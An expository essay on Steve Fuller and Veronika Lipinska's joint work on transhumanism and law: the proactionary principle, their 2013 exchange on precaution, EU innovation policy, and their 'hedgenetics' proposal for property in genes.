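# Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska on transhumanism and law

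## The two authors, their joint writings and the idea they shared

Steve Fuller, a sociologist and philosopher at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska, who studied law at Warwick and at Lund in Sweden, wrote together on transhumanism between about 2013 and 2016. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use science and technology to extend their distinctive capacities, even if this radically changes their bodies. Fuller and Lipinska wanted law and the state to adopt it, whereas most of its defenders have argued from individual freedom and the market. They argued that governments should treat calculated risk-taking as necessary to human progress and stop making the avoidance of harm their first priority in policy.

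The joint record is small, one short book and three much shorter pieces:

- An e-mail exchange on legal principles from March 2013, Briggle, Fuller and colleagues (2013), *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"*, fills seven pages of an online journal, and two other philosophers wrote much of it.
- Fuller and Lipinska's *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) is the book, and the only long work. It has 153 numbered pages, the bibliography starts on page 139, and one of the four chapters deals with law.
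- A four-page encyclopedia entry, "Transhumanism", followed in 2015.
- A chapter on gender and the feminist theorist Donna Haraway came out around the turn of 2016 in a collection by many hands, *The Future of Social Epistemology*. Fuller (2015), in *Christmas Message 2015*, names Lipinska as its co-author.

### What each brought to the partnership

Fuller, a New Yorker born in 1959, studied history and sociology at Columbia and earned a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at Pittsburgh, according to PESA Agora's *Steve Fuller*. His chair at Warwick is in social epistemology, the study of how a society ought to organise its pursuit of knowledge, and he founded the field's journal in 1987. By the time he wrote with Lipinska, he had been publishing books for over twenty years, and several themes of their joint work were already in print.

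The main work is Fuller's *Humanity 2.0* (2011), a 265-page book on what "human" has meant and might come to mean. In a comment for the publisher, Stephen Turner of the University of South Florida praised it for combining biology, theology and technology policy, which are seldom brought together. Writing alone in a 2012 article on the political economy of the same subject, Fuller gives five reasons why humanity is about to renegotiate its collective identity. Digital technology shapes everyday life, and biotechnology promises to extend the human condition. Ecological awareness is growing, and so is the sense that humans and other animals are biologically alike. People also increasingly feel for animals and even androids, at a time when national health budgets are under strain.

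The second half of the article turns to welfare policy and ends with a thought experiment about health care. Fuller claims there that the benchmark for a just liberal society is moving from the "potential" to the "virtual", or roughly from what a member of our species could grow into to what could count as human in some other form. In a note he traces the article to a 2009 piece and says that it forms the core of the third chapter of his 2011 book. Fuller had therefore linked human enhancement to the welfare state before Lipinska finished her first degree, although the link looks at first like a lawyer's contribution. Palgrave Macmillan advertised *The Proactionary Imperative* as the third book in a trilogy by Fuller.

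Lipinska was at the start of her career. Her Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Veronika Lipinska, LLM*, lists a BA in Law and Sociology from Warwick (2012) and a master's degree in International and European Tax Law from Lund (2013). It also lists two legal internships and two posts as a legal assistant, but no doctorate, academic post or qualification to practise. The book's library record lists her in Warwick's Department of Law, while the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, which published the 2013 exchange, lists her at Lund. She was probably listed at each university because she had studied or was studying there.

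Tax law is not closely related to patents, medical research and personhood, the legal matters that the joint writings cover. Lipinska's stated interests in jurisprudence, tax design and the effect of present policies on "future generations" are closer, and so are her politics. The biography describes her as a strong advocate of the state, which she sees as a guardian of freedom and a facilitator of science and entrepreneurship. That position is unusual among transhumanists. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) describes a movement that developed alongside libertarianism and whose dominant Silicon Valley wing is strongly anti-government, though he also notes a minority of social democrats.

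### Precaution and the principle Max More set against it

The word "proactionary" in the book's title comes from a dispute about regulation. The precautionary principle holds that a possible serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. The principle has no single wording, and its two best-known versions, both quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle*, differ a good deal in strength.

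At the 1992 Rio summit, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The 1998 Wingspread statement goes further. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, drops the reference to cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

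The burden of proof determines which side must make its case, and so which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose ten years of studies have failed to settle whether a new pesticide harms people. Under the Wingspread rule, the manufacturer has not made its case, so the pesticide stays off the market. If the burden were on the pesticide's opponents instead, it could be sold on the same evidence.

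Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed the proactionary principle as a reversal of the precautionary principle. He drafted it after a 2004 online summit of the Extropy Institute, which he had co-founded, and released a first version of *The Proactionary Principle*, with seven points, for public comment. In version 1.2 (2005), he refers to "nine component principles" but lists ten.

The first point puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction, on the ground that freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity. Under most of the others, a regulator should count the benefits lost by giving up a technology as well as the harms avoided, judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. The regulator should restrict an activity only if its potential impact is both probable and severe, discount the harm where people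 could adapt to it, and keep the restriction proportionate. Under the last point, the regulator should reopen the decision when conditions may have changed.

Max More's proactionary principle is more moderate than its reputation. More allows restrictions and wants regulators to hear all affected parties. He prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, following the model of the common law, which makes people pay for injuries in proportion to how far they could have foreseen them.

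More's case against precaution is weaker than his positive proposal. He charges its defenders with assuming the worst case, ignoring natural dangers and treating regulation as if it cost nothing. These complaints fit a version he quotes without a source, under which society would permit no new technology until science had proved it harmless. They also fit the Wingspread version fairly well, but they fit the Rio version poorly, because it sets a threshold of seriousness and calls for cost-effective measures. More points out both differences but still condemns all versions together.

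### From a rule for regulators to a new left and right

Max More had written a procedure for deciding about technologies, and Fuller turned the pair of principles into a theory of political parties. He first did this alone, in a May 2012 newspaper column for Project Syndicate, *The Future of Ideological Conflict*. He proposed there that attitudes to risk could reinvent the distinction between left and right. Several sentences of the column reappear almost word for word at the opening of the joint book's first chapter.

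The argument in *The Proactionary Imperative* starts from the French National Assembly of 1789, where supporters of King and Church sat to the president's right and their opponents to the left. Fuller and Lipinska think the two sides were divided over the burden of proof. The right assumed that the past dictates the future until someone shows otherwise, and the left rejected that assumption. The authors remark that judges face a version of this dispute whenever they choose which past cases to treat as precedents.

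They then give the two sides different ideas of what is possible. Aristotle thought the possible was close to the probable, as shown by past experience. The medieval theologian John Duns Scotus widened it to whatever one can conceive without contradiction. A conservative who thinks like Aristotle will conclude from long-lived customs that we have already seen most of what humans can be, while a radical who follows Scotus will conclude that we have seen very little of it. In their account, liberals and socialists are both on the radical side, but differ over whether there is one right future to aim at or many to keep open.

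Fuller and Lipinska hold that this original question no longer separates the parties and that the axis needs to turn ninety degrees. In a 2014 interview, Breakthrough's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, Fuller described the left as an uneasy alliance of technocrats and communitarians, and the right as one of libertarians and traditionalists. He predicted that communitarians and traditionalists would join in a precautionary, "down-wing" or Green camp, and technocrats and libertarians in a proactionary, "up-wing" camp, whose colour is black, for the sky beyond the Earth. He took "up-wing" from the futurist FM-2030, who used it in the 1970s for people who accept no human predicament as permanent. The book calls the precautionary pole the "New Right" and the proactionary pole the "New Left".

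Fuller's version of the proactionary principle differs from More's. Fuller told Breakthrough that the welfare state was never the safety net it was advertised as. He said it taxed people, compelled them to attend school and nationalised health care to prepare them for future challenges, which in his view makes it more proactionary than precautionary. He does not object to coercion in principle, so long as those in power name a positive goal against which others can judge them. More starts from people's freedom to innovate and expects the state to justify interfering. His arguments about the burden of proof do not support a state that pushes its citizens towards risk.

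There is little evidence for the forecast of a new political axis. Fuller and Lipinska cite falling voter turnout, but turnout can fall for many reasons. In the interview, Fuller pointed to an article about the Pope's environmentalism and to the Breakthrough Institute, his host, as a promising broker between technocrats and libertarians. He granted that winning elections on such a programme was "another matter entirely".

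David and Meredith make the better historical point in their *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*. The left always had romantics, such as William Morris, and technocrats, such as the Fabians, and the right had similar splits in the nineteenth century. Those disputes ran alongside the conflict over who gets what and never replaced it. The reviewers argue that they could replace it only if technology abolished scarcity, which it has not done so far.

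### The encyclopedia entry

Fuller and Lipinska explain what they meant by transhumanism most plainly in their entry for the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Ethics, Science, Technology, and Engineering*. A prepublication copy on a blog, *Transhumanism*, has no byline, only the words "University of Warwick", but the authorship is fairly secure. Lipinska's biography at the Lifeboat Foundation credits her as co-author, and Farman cites the published entry, at pages 410 to 413, as the work of Fuller and Lipinska. It is unknown who wrote which part.

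Fuller and Lipinska define transhumanism as the belief that the "indefinite projection" of the qualities that most clearly set humans apart is worth pursuing for its own sake, even if it means radically altering our material nature. They distinguish it from posthumanism, which removes humans from the centre of value altogether and so is more compatible with Green politics. Transhumanists think the Enlightenment has not gone far enough, while posthumanists think it went too far.

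The distinction is clearer in theory than in the movement itself. Farman observes that transhumanists often claim the Enlightenment as their heritage while also looking forward to machine intelligence that makes humans obsolete. Under the entry's definition, that hope is transhumanist only if the machines carry on something distinctively human.

Fuller and Lipinska trace the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley in the 1950s. Darwin's theory implied that humans, like any species, should expect to go extinct. Huxley replied that we are the only species able to understand evolution as a whole, and that this gives us a duty to direct it. The entry covers Huxley's hopes only briefly. According to Farman, Huxley called for "techniques of spiritual development" in his 1957 essay and left out the space travel and reproductive technology he wrote about elsewhere.

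Much of the rest is theology. Fuller and Lipinska sort transhumanists by two early Christian heresies, both of which, they say, held that humans could recover the divine standing lost in Eden. They link the Pelagians, who wanted heaven on earth, to Aubrey de Grey, who hopes to extend the life of the human body indefinitely. They link the Arians, who wanted earth in heaven, to Ray Kurzweil, who expects minds to leave the body for computers and spread through the universe. The labels are loose, since church historians know Arius for teaching that the Son was a created being, and Pelagius for denying that Adam's sin had crippled the human will. But the contrast is still a useful way to distinguish life extension from mind uploading, even without the history.

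Fuller and Lipinska also argue that Enlightenment Deists and Unitarians revived these heresies politically, in the idea of a social contract under which people make their own laws and inherited privilege counts for nothing. In their account, written constitutions then served as "modernist bibles". They acknowledge darker successors too, linking the Arian strand to Russian Cosmism under the Soviets and the Pelagian strand to the Italian Futurists, whose leading theorist won Mussolini's favour.

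More's principle appears near the end as an article of "transhumanist faith", in a passage about a climate in which people will take more risks "with themselves, other people and the world at large". The principle began as a checklist for regulators, but here it has become an attitude to life. The risks to other people raise questions of consent and liability that cannot be resolved by an attitude.

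Fuller and Lipinska leave the movement's political future open. It might be a heresy, a totalitarian vanguard or a libertarian elite, and "perhaps there is even room for a renovated welfare state" that upholds enhancement as a fundamental human right. This last suggestion both fits Lipinska's view of the state and continues Fuller's earlier work on welfare, so it is unclear which of them it came from. They give it only one sentence and do not say who would owe the right or how a court would enforce it.

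## Should legal principles decide risky cases? The 2013 exchange

Fuller and Lipinska's earliest joint publication is the clearest record of what each of them thought, because every contribution is attributed by name. From 20 to 22 March 2013 they argued by e-mail with J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle, two philosophers at the University of North Texas who had written a paper on the precautionary and proactionary principles. Briggle and colleagues published the e-mails in the same journal as the paper. The dispute was about how much a general principle should settle when a government must decide on a risky technology before the evidence is in.

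### Holbrook and Briggle's case for judgement

Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, start with hydraulic fracturing (fracking), in which engineers pump fluid into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. The first trial, in Kansas in 1947, went poorly, but earlier work on cracking rock gave the engineers some reason to carry on. In 1949 drillers treated 332 wells, and average production rose by 75%. The engineers had learned about yield, but not whether the chemicals in the fluid would reach groundwater. Companies that profit from drilling benefit from acting early, while neighbours who depend on the water benefit from waiting.

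Holbrook and Briggle argue that neither the precautionary nor the proactionary principle can settle such a conflict, because the two differ only in degree. A precautionary regulator wants to know more before acting, and a proactionary one is willing to learn more afterwards, but neither wants to act in total ignorance or wait for certainty. More's proactionary principle leaves room for restrictions, and many defenders of precaution agree that regulators should consider the harm of doing nothing, so two sensible officials could start from different principles and write much the same permit.

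The same principle can also lead to opposite decisions. If precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, an environmentalist will think of polluted water and an investor of lost returns. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, is cautious about fracking and bold about solar and wind power. In what Holbrook and Briggle call the "cynical story", officials use principles to disguise decisions they have already made on other grounds. In the "hopeful story", a principle gives people a starting point for arguing openly about what they value. It can guide their judgement, but someone still has to decide.

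They propose talking about a "burden of risk" instead of a burden of proof. Officials would decide who should do the research, who should bear each possible harm, and who should repair it. For example, a driller might pay for groundwater tests while the state insures the neighbours. This proposal is the most useful part of the paper because it gives regulators options between approval and refusal.

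The philosophical argument is weaker. Borrowing terms from Kant, Holbrook and Briggle hold that people who act on a predetermined principle are not really acting, because they have not given themselves the principle. But a legislature that adopts a rule this year and follows it next year has given itself that rule. They also describe the EU's non-discrimination requirement, which stops a regulator from singling out one company, as a standard of fairness. Such a requirement protects companies only if officials accept it before they see the case.

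### Lipinska on what a principle adds

Lipinska wrote the first e-mail in Briggle and colleagues, on 20 March. She granted that both camps want someone to evaluate the risks, and called this "risk assessment", which means estimating how likely and how bad a harm is. She placed the precautionary principle in "risk management", which means deciding what to do about the harm. By then the scientists have reported, and the policy maker needs a view of how much risk is acceptable to choose between "the green or the red button". In her opinion, Holbrook and Briggle had turned the principle into a mere "tool for inquiry".

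She had found a real gap. Suppose two towns receive the same report that drilling has a one in fifty chance of spoiling their water. One town accepts the risk and the other refuses. They agree on the facts and on how much anyone needs to know before acting, so a scale of how much knowledge to require can't account for their disagreement.

Holbrook agreed that the paper weakened precaution as a principle, replying, "This is the point." But he disputed her order of events. In his reading of European Commission policy, officials first notice a possible harm and scientific uncertainty about it, then invoke precaution and place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Assessment and management "really come into play" only after that.

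EU law fits Lipinska's order better. Donati (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle under European Union Law*, finds that authorities may act on precaution only after experts have assessed the risk scientifically, and that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Donati also classes precaution as a principle of risk management. Holbrook was right, though, that the decision to invoke it is political. The Commission called the choice to act or not "eminently political" in 2000.

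The next day Holbrook suggested that Lipinska wanted to replace one automatic principle with another. She rejected this and said she favoured "sound rational judgement". She saw principles as "umbrella concepts" that cover a range of solutions. In her view, they give policy a direction and help people interpret it, but nobody can reduce them to procedures. She wondered whether she was too attached to the lawyer's way of seeing them. She wrote that principles play a part in every case that goes to court, although lawyers constantly argue about how far judges may rely on them.

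By this point the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Holbrook and Briggle want principles to orient judgement, and Lipinska wants them to guide interpretation. Neither she nor Holbrook said how good a reason an official needs for departing from a principle.

### Fuller on human purpose and judges

Fuller raised a much larger question in Briggle and colleagues: "What is a human being for?" In his account, precautionary people see humans as part of nature and find meaning in accepting this. Proactionary people think nature has no meaning until humans use it for their own ends. He wrote that people compromise in particular cases but begin from one side or the other, depending on whether they see uncertainty as a threat or an opportunity.

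A regulator doesn't need to answer this question. Parents may want strict tests for pesticides because their children drink the water, without having any opinion about humanity's place in nature. Briggle had already made the related point that someone can be "a proactionary" in outlook even if no formula turns that outlook into policy.

Fuller's argument about judges is more useful. He wrote that principles have no limit to their reach, but a judgement has to settle one case, so principles must limit one another. Judges differ mainly in which principle they put first. He compared this to "lexicographic ordering", a term he took from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a lower principle counts only once a decision satisfies the higher one. Taken strictly, the comparison undermines his point, because a judge who ranked precaution first in this sense would turn to proaction only to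 break ties, and so would follow something close to the decision procedure that Holbrook feared. Fuller probably meant a presumption that good evidence can overturn.

Fuller also appealed to the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for the idea that a judge who decides a case also decides what is best for society in the long term. He concluded that judges use case law "to advance political agendas" and that Dworkin "gleefully admits it". This overstates Dworkin's position. Dworkin thought judges must draw on political morality, but he distinguished arguments about people's rights from arguments about collective goals, and wanted judges to leave the goals mainly to legislatures. A landowner's claim that nobody may poison the well is about rights, while the question of whether a region should accept some danger to its water in return for cheap gas is mostly about goals. Dworkin therefore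 offers little support for a judge who wants to push society towards risk.

### Fracking under two burdens of proof

Fuller used fracking to show why the ranking of principles matters. A judge could presume that fracking is bad until its promoters demonstrate "minimal damage", or good until its opponents demonstrate "probable damage". Fuller gave no figures, but hypothetical ones can show the difference.

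Suppose a company applies to drill near a town's wells. One study finds gas in the water near older drilling sites. A second cannot rule out that the gas was there before the drilling. A third finds no contamination, but it lasted only two years. Experts put the chance of serious contamination between 2% and 40%.

If the company has to show that damage will be minimal, it fails, because a 40% chance of damage is still possible. The town then keeps its water and does without the gas. If the opponents have to show, on the same evidence, that damage is probable, they also fail, because even the highest estimate is below one half, and the drilling goes ahead. The table adds three cases in which the experts agree.

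| Chance of serious contamination | Promoters must show minimal damage | Opponents must show probable damage |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 1%, experts agree | Drilling allowed | Drilling allowed |
| 2% to 40%, experts disagree | Drilling refused | Drilling allowed |
| 20%, experts agree | Drilling refused | Drilling allowed |
| 80%, experts agree | Drilling refused | Drilling refused |

The two presumptions give different results even when all the experts agree on 20%. Fuller changed both which side must prove its case and how much danger counts, and "minimal" is much lower than "probable". His example therefore supports Lipinska's view that a principle contains a judgement about acceptable risk.

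It also counts against the claim that the two principles differ little in practice. They lead to the same decision when the danger is tiny or overwhelming, but to different decisions in between, where regulators most need help. In *Knowledge kills action*, a later version of their paper, Holbrook and Briggle give the example of fracking. New York imposed a moratorium while it studied the effects, whereas Texas and Pennsylvania let companies drill and dealt with problems along the way. The states differ in many other respects, so the contrast does not prove that a principle caused the difference in policy, but it does show how far apart the policies can be.

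A permit with conditions would narrow the gap. The state could require tests of the wells before drilling, a deposit to pay for any clean-up, and a halt at the first sign of contamination. Conditions work less well when the harm can't be undone. If money cannot restore an aquifer, the state must still decide whether to allow the drilling at all.

### Holbrook's charge of smuggling

Holbrook's most serious objection was to Fuller's appeal to human purpose. In Briggle and colleagues, he wrote that people can use principles to sneak both politics and philosophy into policy. A philosopher might welcome philosophy in general, but this would be "a particular philosophy, with an already-determined view of the future of humanity". A court that adopted the proactionary presumption in a fracking case for Fuller's reasons would also be endorsing the view that nature exists to serve human ends.

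Lipinska agreed that people often use principles to disguise a foregone conclusion, but she replied that policies realise our visions of the future in any case, so nobody can separate policies from values. Fuller wanted committed precautionaries and proactionaries to organise as parties and sharpen their differences, so that everyone else could see what was at stake. This would deal with the disguise, but it suits elections and parliaments better than courts, where a judge would be applying one party's vision to people who had voted against it.

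Briggle closed the exchange on 22 March and was more conciliatory. He was happy to discuss principles as long as they led people to deeper questions about who we are and where we should go, and he credited Fuller with doing this consistently. He worried about people who use principles to stop such conversations, as he thought the founders of medical ethics had done.

In *Knowledge kills action*, Holbrook and Briggle thank Fuller and Lipinska for "productive exchanges" but do not discuss the e-mails. In 2013 they had concluded that principles "cannot be predetermined". In the later version they move closer to Lipinska, concluding that principles "should not be treated as decision procedures", as she had already said. They do not address her distinction between assessment and management, or Fuller's argument that judges have to rank principles.

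Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) reply to both pairs of authors in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*. They define a principle as a norm that creates an obligation, which stands unless it clashes with another obligation of the same type. This is a better answer than the 2013 e-mails gave, because an official can use it to work out what it takes to depart from a principle.

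They concede to Fuller and Lipinska that caution is not always part of good decision-making, since people sometimes have good reasons to put gains ahead of safety. They confine the precautionary principle to uncertain risks that fall on people who have not consented. Even there, other public goals can outweigh it. For example, societies accept that road traffic endangers people who have not consented, because making it safe would cost too much. They add that the fact that humans innovate does not show that we have a duty to.

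Consent hardly comes up in the e-mails, although it matters a lot in the fracking case. The company chooses the risk, but the people who drink the water bear much of it, which is a reason to ask more of the company than of its opponents, whatever one believes about human purpose.

### Does precaution fix the outcome?

Lipinska treated the two principles differently. She called precaution a "cookie-cutter" that fixes the outcome and leaves no room for judgement, while proaction allows the full range of options, sometimes "even including precautionary options". This contradicts her own account of principles as umbrella concepts, which implies that precaution also covers a range of solutions. She had also begun by insisting that precaution involves a value judgement about acceptable risk, and people can make that judgement in more than one way. She could have argued more modestly that officials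 who rely on precaution usually end up saying no, but she cited no cases.

EU law does not support the cookie-cutter claim either. As Donati explains, authorities must take precaution into account when an uncertain risk threatens health or the environment. They have to examine the scientific evidence, give reasons, and revisit a measure when new findings appear. They must also weigh costs and benefits, as an EU court confirmed in 2018. But they remain free to decide whether and how to act, and have no set list of measures to follow. Judges intervene mainly against manifest errors and breaches of procedure.

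The OECD's *The PP and innovation* uses a thought experiment to illustrate the range of options. A regulator who already knows about global warming has to rule on the first steam engine. The regulator could ban it, allow it outright, authorise it subject to regular reviews of its effects, or begin with small trials.

This freedom has limits. In *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, Leonelli (2021) treats precaution as an inner limit on the EU institutions' discretion. Donati adds that authorities must put health and the environment ahead of economic considerations. EU law therefore favours protection, as Lipinska suspected, but does not require a particular result. It is also milder than the precautionary presumption in Fuller's fracking example, because an authority needs scientific grounds for concern before it can restrict anything.

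Lipinska's claims about the precautionary principle's legal status are more accurate. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires environmental policy to rest on the principle, and Donati reports that most legal scholars now regard it as binding. Lipinska was also right that it had spread beyond environmental policy. The EU's Court of Justice applied it to public health in 1998, and people now invoke it most often in that field. EU laws on food, toys and biocides also refer to it.

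She attributed the spread to a public desire for "preservation", but that explanation fits the public health cases poorly, since protecting people from illness is different from keeping things as they are. Fuller's explanation was more plausible. He thought precaution already had some standing in international environmental law and suited governments used to seeing the welfare state as a form of protection.

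### The innovation principle

In 2013 Holbrook and Briggle observed that no official policy cited the proactionary principle, and Lipinska regretted that nobody had yet raised it to a higher level. Its nearest counterpart in the EU dates from the same year. According to the OECD, an industry group called the European Risk Forum wrote to the presidents of the EU institutions, asking them to have the impact on innovation assessed whenever a policy or regulation was under consideration. *Innovation principle trap* (2018), a briefing by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the Forum as a lobby for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel corporations.

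The European Commission outlined an "innovation principle" in 2016. The Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* says the principle requires officials to consider innovation when they prepare and implement legislation, while upholding Europe's standards. The principle is part of "Tool #22" in the Commission's guidance on law-making.

The innovation principle has little legal standing. Reins and Ala-Lahti, in *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law*, trace it to several policy documents and one non-binding legislative document. Renda, Dell’Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission, contrast it with the precautionary principle, which appears in the treaty. They find that criticisms from 2019, including that it lacks a clear legal basis and an accepted definition,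 still largely apply.

Officials often ignore it, too. Commission staff prepare impact assessments before proposing a law. Renda and colleagues examined 219 of these assessments from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 40 (18%) explicitly assessed the effects on research and innovation. The Commission's scrutiny board had reported 35% for 2017–2018.

Some advocates want to give the innovation principle more weight. ITIF, an American think tank, asked the European Commission to make the principle the guideline for EU digital regulation in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025). The Commission proposed the Act in September 2026, along with a separate proposal on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited trials of new products, sometimes with exemptions from existing rules (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). The Commission's *Questions and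 answers on the European Innovation Act* covers research procurement, finance backed by intellectual property, and sandboxes, but does not mention the innovation principle. In it, the Commission also denies that sandboxes are a way to deregulate.

Even if the innovation principle were added to the treaty, it would still differ from the proactionary principle. Officials would have to consider the effects on innovation, but opponents of a technology would not have to prove that it does harm. An official faced with the disputed evidence about the town's wells could record what a refusal would cost the drilling industry and still refuse the permit. Sandboxes are closer to More's idea of learning by acting, but they keep the safeguards and supervision, so even a cautious regulator could easily approve of them.

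## Property in genes and the law of risky research in the 2014 book

Consent is central to the last chapter of Fuller and Lipinska's book, "A Legal and Political Framework for the Proactionary Principle", though it hardly came up in the 2013 e-mails. Fuller and Lipinska want a new kind of property in inherited genes and a right, or perhaps a duty, for citizens to take part in risky science. This chapter is the closest to Lipinska's legal training, but the book has no preface that divides the credit, and Fuller says "we" when he discusses these proposals, so there is no good reason to treat them as hers alone.

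### Inherited wealth and inherited genes

Fuller and Lipinska approach the subject of property through eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children and which traits they inherit. In *The Proactionary Imperative* they observe that by the late nineteenth century, when Francis Galton coined the term, people had bred animals and plants with great success but had left their own descent to inheritance law, which passed capital down family lines. Fuller and Lipinska think people should also take responsibility for the genes they pass on. In the book's third chapter, *Proactionary Biology* (2014), they defend returning to such an old idea by arguing that historians can find points at which events might have gone another way, and that people today may still be able to follow a path their predecessors did not take.

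Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, quotes Fuller and Lipinska as writing, "Yes, this is eugenics." They add that they mean neither the old version run by an authoritarian state nor a market in which parents order whatever enhancements they like.

*God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat*, from the blog Utopia or Dystopia, objects that Fuller does not face up to the record of eugenics outside Nazi Germany. This is a serious problem for the book because Fuller and Lipinska look back to the early welfare state, and welfare states sterilised people. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure from officials. A programme that rejects authoritarian government can therefore still do this kind of harm.

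Fuller later answered a similar charge without Lipinska. In *Social Epistemology Transformed*, a review of a book that Fuller wrote alone, Lynch (2016) predicted a eugenics that would favour "the select few at the expense of the many". In his reply, *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference*, Fuller (2016) conceded that welfare-state eugenicists had crude ideas of ability and disability that led to unfortunate policies, but he still thinks they were heading in the right direction. He expects people who know their own genetics to decide responsibly whether to have children, much as good citizens consider the whole society when they vote. That would remove the official who orders a sterilisation but not the crude ideas, and neighbours and insurers would have their own views on which decisions are responsible.

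### How hedgenetics would work

The book's proposal for property in genes is called "hedgenetics", after the hedge fund. An investor hedges by taking a position that offsets a possible loss. According to Scalambrino, hedgenetics would similarly protect gene patent holders against changes in the value of their genetic information.

The scheme has two steps. First, the state would allow patents on genes. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention. Because the patent normally goes to whoever did the laboratory work, Fuller and Lipinska accept that it can hurt the person who supplied the genes. So in the second step, society would decide who may hold such a patent and under what restrictions. Fuller and Lipinska want to reverse the usual result and create "a collective right to gene ownership compatible with the duty of genetic stewardship".

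The holders would own information rather than tissue, but it is less clear who they would be. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, the second part of his 2014 interview with the Breakthrough Institute, Fuller spoke of intellectual property in one's own genome, for which the bearer would be responsible. That sounds like an individual right. The reviewer at Utopia or Dystopia understood the owners to be groups, who would benefit when others study or share their genes. David and Meredith, who call the scheme "hedgenomics", describe people with a shared genetic condition pooling their resources. The phrase "collective right" supports the reviewers' reading, but the group could be a family, a patients' association or an ethnic group, and the politics would be very different in each case.

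The owners would presumably license researchers and take a share of the earnings, since the comparison with an investment would otherwise make little sense. But neither Fuller in the interview nor any of these reviewers mentions a royalty rate, a rule for admitting members or a way to settle disputes within the group.

Fuller and Lipinska argue that "not allowing genes to be patented opens doors for abuse", because without regulation a victim has no law to invoke. This is wrong, because a patient can already sue a doctor who takes samples without proper consent, and privacy laws in many places cover genetic data, whether or not anyone holds a patent.

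Patents are also a poor fit for inherited genes. *Property in human genetic material* (Pila 2020) explains that an invention must usually be new and inventive to be patented, and that a patent expires after 20 years and gives its holder only a power to exclude others. A gene inherited from a grandmother is not new, and a duty of stewardship across generations can hardly lapse after 20 years. In June 2013, a year before the book came out, the US Supreme Court also ruled against the testing company Myriad Genetics, holding that merely isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable. European law is more generous to applicants who can show an industrial use, but it doesn't give the patent to the people who carry the gene. Fuller and Lipinska would need a new kind of right, and they do call hedgenetics a "new legal concept".

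David and Meredith see a paradox in calling genes intellectual property when a group holds them in common to keep companies from taking exclusive control of them. They assume that collective ownership puts the genes in the public domain, but it need not. Anyone can use what is in the public domain without paying and on any terms, whereas a group of owners could give universities free access and charge drug companies.

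Scalambrino has a more practical worry, that a legislature might take the first step, making genes patentable, and never take the second. Carriers would then be worse off than with no scheme, because companies would have stronger patents and carriers would get nothing in return. The obvious remedy is to put both steps into one statute, though a legislature could later amend it.

### Property in the body in existing law

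In common law countries such as England and the United States, people do not own their bodies in any conventional sense, though most assume they do. Donna Dickenson explains in *Property in the Body* that the common law generally treats tissue, once it has left the body, as abandoned or as never having belonged to anyone.

The best-known case is *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990). Doctors removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia, then called him back several times for more samples. Researchers used his unusually active immune cells to make a cell line that could grow indefinitely and had an estimated commercial value of $3 million. The California Supreme Court let Moore sue over the doctors' failure to tell him about their research and financial interests, but it denied him any property right in the cells. The majority feared that property claims would expose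 innocent researchers to lawsuits, and it regarded the patented cell line as the inventors' work.

Patients fared better in *Yearworth v North Bristol NHS Trust* (2009). Several men had stored semen before treatment for testicular cancer, and the hospital negligently let it perish. The English Court of Appeal held that the men owned the samples for the purposes of their claim. Dickenson notes that the case involved no commercial interests, and she cautions against assuming that courts will treat women's eggs the same way, even though women put much more labour into supplying them.

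*Yearworth* would not have made Moore rich, because the money is in the invention derived from the bodily material. Pila explains that the law usually presumes that the material belongs to the person it came from and the invention to the inventor. Both cases concerned material from identifiable patients, whereas hedgenetics would cover information that relatives and strangers also carry.

French law starts from the principle that the human body is outside commerce. Dickenson reports that France's national ethics committee wanted products made from donated tissue to be priced to cover only the labour of researchers and manufacturers, with no financial benefit for the patient. This rests on Kant's argument that a person cannot be both an owner and a thing owned. Hedgenetics plainly violates that principle. But where companies may profit from the tissue anyway, as in California, denying property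 to the patient does not keep the body out of the market. Justice Allen Broussard made this point in *Moore*, dissenting on the property claim.

By 2018 American courts had begun to recognise some property in genetic information. *Progressive Genetic Ownership* (Roberts, 2018) describes two cases from 2017. In Florida, Isaac and Laura Perlmutter accused Harold Peerenboom of scheming to obtain their DNA during a neighbourhood dispute, and a trial court found that they had enough of a property right in the information to bring a claim. In Alaska, Michael Cole bought an ancestry test and later found his results on a public website. A federal court let his case go ahead, partly because an Alaskan statute gives people an exclusive property interest in their genetic information. Both were early rulings on whether a claim could proceed.

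Roberts separates three rights that an owner might have: to exclude others, to get access to the data, and to make money from it. The Florida and Alaska cases concern the right to exclude. Patients who complained in 2016 that Myriad would not release their full test results were asking for access. Hedgenetics depends on groups having the right to make money from the data, which neither ruling recognized.

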